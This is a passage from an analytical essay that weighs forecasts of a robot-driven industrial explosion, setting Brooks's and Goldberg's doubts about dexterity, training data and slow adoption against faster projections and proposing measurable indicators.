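Forethought estimates that an industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention that an intelligence explosion gets, which may explain why so few forecasts give a date for it. Forethought measures its own doubling times from when cheap AI can direct nearly all physical work, so they estimate how fast the industrial explosion would be, not when it would start.

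Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, has been more specific. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to grade until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives the latest grades. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) explains his predictions for the ten years to the end of 2035.

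| Forecast | Date | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids are in 10% of American homes | By 2030 | The head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks |
| Factories make humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, or perhaps 5 to 10 million, if demand jumps at the end of 2027 | End of 2030 | Denain and Rivière |
| Shops sell a robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one | Brooks |
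| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and, he hopes, 2040 | Brooks |
| Robot hands in everyday use come close to human hands | Not by 2036 | Brooks |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Brooks |

None of these forecasts comes with a probability. Denain and Rivière have released questions about robotics with the forecasting site Metaculus, where people can give probabilities that others can later score.

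The first forecast in the table would require about 13 million humanoids in American homes. World production was about 16,000 in 2025. If it kept doubling every six months, factories would have made a total of about 5.5 million humanoids by the end of 2029 and 22 million by the end of 2030. More than half of those 22 million would have to be in American homes.

Denain and Rivière's estimates fall as the two consider more factors. Extending the current trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Comparing robot production with wartime industries gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, and accounting for the time needed to build factories and make gears lowers that to 5 to 10 million. Even the lowest estimate assumes that robots become able to do most manual work within about a year.

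### How earlier forecasts turned out

Promises of useful robots, including Moravec's household robots, have often gone unfulfilled. Brooks now says that a slide he was showing audiences in 1998 made much the same sales pitch for humanoids that companies make today.

Production targets have not been much more reliable. Agility Robotics aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year at its factory, RoboFab, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently builds 150 to 500, or 1.5% to 5% of the target. The company could still reach the target, since an underused factory can increase production quickly when orders arrive. UBTECH's new plant also has capacity for far more robots than the company has shown it can sell, so announced capacity is a poor guide to how many robots a factory will make.

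Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which the leaders of several companies that make humanoid robots tried to lower expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well. In 2026 he marked two of them correct 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no one would deploy a robot that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He has seen no convincing demonstration of either.

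But these predictions took the form "no earlier than", so they could be wrong only if something happened before the stated date. Someone who had said in 2018 that neither robot would ever exist would have scored just as well. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they are not humanoids.

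Other doubts are even harder to assess. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Perlongo (2016) answered "Probably Not in Your Lifetime", a prediction no one can check for decades.

Doubters can also miss rapid growth. Brooks admits he did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. The company had launched it 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates that as growth of 38% a year, which he considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate the total doubles every 2.2 years, less than half as fast as Binder and Forethought expect of an industry that builds itself.

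### Can robots learn to use their hands without touch?

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure plan to teach their robots mainly with videos of people doing manual tasks. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object has started to slip.

Supporters of this plan point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data beat decades of careful engineering. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts a listener needs. Image networks have a structure, inspired by cells in the brains of cats and monkeys, that lets them recognise an object anywhere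 in a picture. Language models receive text split into tokens. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

People rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she drops matches and takes four times as long.

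Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a policy goes straight from sensor data to the next movement. If so, a robot would need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Because this still requires basic research, he puts the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

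One reply is that the woman did light the match. She could still see it and feel forces in the rest of her hand, so robots might also manage with less than full human touch. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory jobs require, and that without touch no one can reach into a bag and pick out an object they can't see.

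Another reader made a stronger objection. Language models became fluent from text alone, although sceptics had argued that a machine could never master language this way because words refer to things it has not experienced. Brooks agrees that this surprised everyone. Robots might likewise learn to use their hands from enough video.

Results from 2026 give this reply some support. ENPIRE's robots learned to insert pins, and Denain and Rivière cite Physical Intelligence's precise work with simple grippers as a case where software made up for crude hardware. But these robots practised on real objects rather than learning from video alone, and ENPIRE's success check relied partly on force. The results therefore count against the view that robots need humanlike hands, but they don't show that the plan Brooks criticises will work.

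A better test would cover many unfamiliar tasks. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. A robot that did most of these without being trained separately for each would be strong evidence against Brooks's view.

The manufacturing loop may not need such a robot, however. Brooks doubts that humanoids will be able to take over any manual job, but he is much more hopeful about specialised machines. He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles. He expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of machines that people call humanoids, but with wheels and often with two-fingered grippers. A factory designed for such machines could avoid many of the tasks that require human hands, though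 repairs are harder to avoid. When a machine breaks down, someone may have to reach behind a panel and find a loose connector by feel. If robots can't do this, the loop will still need people.

Brooks's warning about walking robots matters less to factories, because robots that aren't yet safe around people could still walk around a factory with no people in it. Doubling a humanoid's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight (2³), so at the same speed, its legs carry eight times the energy when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could safely leave its fenced area in a factory, which would be in 2027.

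He also doubts that robots will become cheap the way computers did. Engineers made computing cheaper by shrinking the components, but a machine that lifts crates has to stay large enough to lift them. In a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes in another post, Brooks allows for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Four-legged robots already look like an exception. According to Denain and Rivière, Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. Cheap models can do less, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, competition and larger production runs can lower prices without making robots smaller.

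### A gap of 100,000 years

The reader who compared hands with language also saw a problem with the comparison, which is that there is no internet full of data on dexterity. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated how much is missing. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, converts the text and images behind a large vision-language model into the time a person would need to read and view them, which comes to about 100,000 years. Robots need video together with the movement commands that go with it. The largest such dataset that anyone had reported contained about one year of data, and a large team with many robots had collected it in just under a year. Dividing one figure by the other gives

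100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

Goldberg does not expect it to take that long. He thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and uses the figure to argue that remote-controlled demonstrations won't produce them soon. He also doesn't think other sources of data can easily fill the gap. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very difficult. Simulation works well for flying and walking but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

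The estimate depends heavily on its assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. The total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year if the amount of new data doubled every year, and in the sixth if it grew tenfold every year.

Robots that do paid work could provide this growth. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. At that rate, the company would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. A million robots, each working eight hours a day and recording everything they did, would collect that much in less than four months.

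Nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful, and they may not be useful until they have the data. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can be useful at one narrow job and then move on to similar ones. Machines from his company, Ambi, went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach because Ambi sells robots built on it, but it does offer a practical way to begin.

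A large amount of data could still contain too little variety. Twenty-two years of handling parcels would teach a robot very little about doing laundry, and Goldberg notes that most industrial robots repeat the same few movements. The million-robot calculation is therefore too optimistic unless the robots do many different jobs.

Robots may not need 100,000 years of data, however. Policies can build on what vision-language models have already learned, and a year of reading contains a different kind of information from a year of arm movements. The fleet that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 needed only a few hours of practice on top of human data, so individual skills can take far less data than Goldberg's figure might suggest. How much data a robot needs to do an unfamiliar job well is still unknown, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also ties the speed of progress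 to the supply of good training data.

### How quickly would people adopt them?

Workplaces would still have to adopt a capable robot. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast forecasts get this step wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform society with "Over decades".

They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products. The last two depend on firms, customers and regulators, who don't move faster just because a laboratory has made a discovery. As Wladawsky-Berger describes their view, AI resembles electricity, the internet and the personal computer, which took years or decades to spread. Their argument concerns AI in general, but it should apply more strongly to robots, which have to be built and delivered.

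Brooks makes a hardware-based version of the argument in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026, the robot-taxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small share of the city's cars.

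When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. He is right that many of them were wrong, but that does not show whether the cycles have shortened. Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is fair, since a process that doubles every year also looks slow at the start, but many technologies that start slowly never speed up.

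The best reply to the argument from slow adoption is that the manufacturing loop needs very few adopters. Waymo has to satisfy passengers and city governments, whereas a robot maker could use its robots in its own factories without persuading anyone else. A single determined buyer can also speed up production. After the war in Ukraine began, production of small piloted drones rose to more than 2 million a year, and Denain and Rivière note that this production started in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. During the Second World War, the American government paid to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, although that still took four years.

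UBTECH already uses some of its own robots in its factory, but it depends on other firms for parts. Suppliers that were slow to automate would hold back even a robot maker that had fully automated its own factory.

### What to measure

Over the next few years, these disagreements should show up in figures that researchers and companies could publish.

| Measurement | Evidence so far | What would favour the fast forecasts |
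|---|---|---|
| Human hours per improvement | Wang's kitchen robot needed about two human repairs for each accepted change to its skills | Hours that keep falling from round to round, on new tasks and under an independent test |
| Human hours per robot, including its parts | UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do | Falling hours in gear and chip factories as well as in assembly |
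| Production doubling time | Six months for humanoids, eight years for robot arms | Doubling within a year at millions of robots a year, with no growth in the workforce |
| Recursive gain in a matched test | None in the physical studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed | Gains that recur over many rounds without shrinking |

Companies could easily undercount the human hours. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and as the requests piled up, waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A figure for robots would have to include the hours worked by engineers and by the people who operate the robots remotely, reset their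 workspaces and rescue them.

Hours per robot can mislead in a similar way. Agility plans to have 500 staff at RoboFab. If they produced 10,000 humanoids a year, each robot would take a twentieth of a worker's year, or roughly 90 hours. That figure would leave out the hours spent making the motors, gears and chips. If Agility bought more of its parts already assembled, its hours per robot would fall even though no one had automated anything.

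A short doubling time is weak evidence unless the number of workers is known, because people in wartime factories have also expanded production very fast. If robot output and the workforce across the supply chain both rose eightfold in three years, this would be ordinary industrial growth. If output rose that much with an unchanged workforce, machines would have taken over most of the additional work.

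The matched test is probably the cheapest of the four, since a laboratory with a few robot arms could run Luo and colleagues' two-round version. Brooks and Goldberg could accept a positive result without changing their minds, because an arm with a two-fingered gripper might get better at learning to pick up mugs and still be unable to replace a worn bearing. To test their doubts, researchers would have to include tasks that depend on touch and that the robot has never practised.
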